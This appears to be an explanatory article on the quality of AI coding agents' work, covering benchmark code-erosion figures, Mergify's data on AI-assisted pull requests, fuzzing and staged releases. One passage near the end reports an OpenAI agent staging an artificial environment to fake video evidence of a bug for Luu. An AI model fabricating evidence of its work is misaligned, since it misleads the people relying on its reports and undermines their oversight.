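| | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share where erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The comparison of averages is fairly convincing, since even projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged only 0.33 for erosion. The difference in how fast the code gets worse is harder to interpret, because one stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while one recorded change in a human project may only fix a typo.

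None of the 15 models solved any problem completely. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That share rises to 28.1% without the tests carried over from earlier stages, and to 66.8% with only the tests of core requirements. In the 14.8% figure, an early mistake counts again at later stages, and some hidden tests cover unusual cases that the requirements don't mention. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

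As the problems progressed, the average pass rate on core requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5% and the cost per stage more than doubled. Decaying code could cause both changes, but later stages may simply be harder. Researchers could test this by giving an agent clean code at a late stage and seeing whether it does better.

Giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But it passed every test at only 18 stages, down from 29, and in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. An agent asked only for working features has little reason to keep the code simple, but asking for simple code may reduce the number of features that work.

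### Changes that break the main branch

Data from working software teams are more favourable to AI. Danjou's *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* analyses about 153,000 merged pull requests from 160 teams over 90 days. The data come from Mergify, which sells a merge queue, a tool that tests an approved pull request together with the latest version of the main branch (the shared copy of the code). Two changes can pass their tests separately but fail together, and the queue catches these failures before they reach the main branch.

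AI-assisted pull requests would have broken the main branch 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for other pull requests. They were also larger, averaging 137 changed lines against 84, so small, easy changes don't explain the difference. Within individual projects, AI-assisted pull requests had the lower rate in 21 of the 27 where the rates differed. If neither group were safer, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

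The two groups may still differ in ways that the data don't show. Mergify recognises AI assistance only when a tool leaves a label, and most of the labelled changes come from Claude Code. Teams that keep those labels may be more careful, and some of the unlabelled changes also involved AI. Even within a project, people may give AI the more isolated jobs, which are less likely to conflict with other people's work.

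Stricter review may be part of the reason for the low failure rate. The pull requests had been approved before they entered the queue, and many teams had added extra checks for AI-assisted changes. The data therefore don't support Danjou's conclusion that teams should stop reviewing AI-assisted code more strictly than other code.

A broken main branch is also only one kind of failure. Tests in the queue can catch two changes that clash, but not duplicated code or a security fault that no test covers. The Mergify figures and the SlopCodeBench results can therefore both be right. Agents may write changes that combine safely now but make the code harder to extend later.

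### Testing with random inputs

A developer can find many faults before release by testing a program with randomly generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. For the booking site, a computer could generate thousands of sequences of bookings, moves and cancellations, then check after each that nobody has received more money back than they paid. The owner doesn't need to think of each sequence, only of a rule that should always hold. But the refund rule wouldn't catch a customer who moves an appointment to get around the cancellation deadline.

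Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a processor company that relied on this method instead of routine code review. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one former employee's account, and the company put more than half of its engineering effort into testing.

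In Luu's experience, language models can write a random tester that finds real bugs within minutes, but it misses basic cases unless a person directs it. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything not protected from degrading will degrade rapidly. Luu has not found a way for agents to keep improving their own tests without outside feedback, either from a person or from the software in use.

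### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The developer monitors errors and complaints, then either extends the release to more customers or rolls it back to the old version. This limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, and customers also reveal requirements that nobody wrote down.

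A staged release can reveal more faults when more people use the software. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 bookings a week and gives the new version to 5% of customers, who make 50 of those bookings. A fault that affects one booking in ten will almost certainly appear in the first week, and the other 950 bookings will be unaffected. A fault that affects one booking in 500 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that week. The shop would need about 1,500 bookings on the new version for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take 30 weeks at this rate. A company with a million bookings a week and the same 5% release would see about 100 cases of the rarer fault in the first week.

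To be noticed, a fault also has to leave a sign that somebody is watching for. A crash appears in the error log, but a wrong refund looks like any other payment, so it goes unnoticed unless a customer complains or the accounts don't add up. A fault that lets someone read other people's bookings may leave no sign.

Luu built a system that turns customers' complaints into proposed fixes. It also tries to add tests that would catch the bug if it came back. A person at Luu's company still reviews every fix, and so far nobody there knows of one for a bug that didn't exist. Customers' complaints are also harder for an agent to fake than evidence it produces itself. In 2025, an OpenAI agent sent Luu a convincing video of a bug appearing after a particular change to the code. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to stage it.

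Rolling back restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new version has already done. It can't recall emails or make leaked data private again, and the shop may have to ask customers to return mistaken refunds. The owner could have the site hold each refund for a day, which would leave time to cancel the wrong ones.
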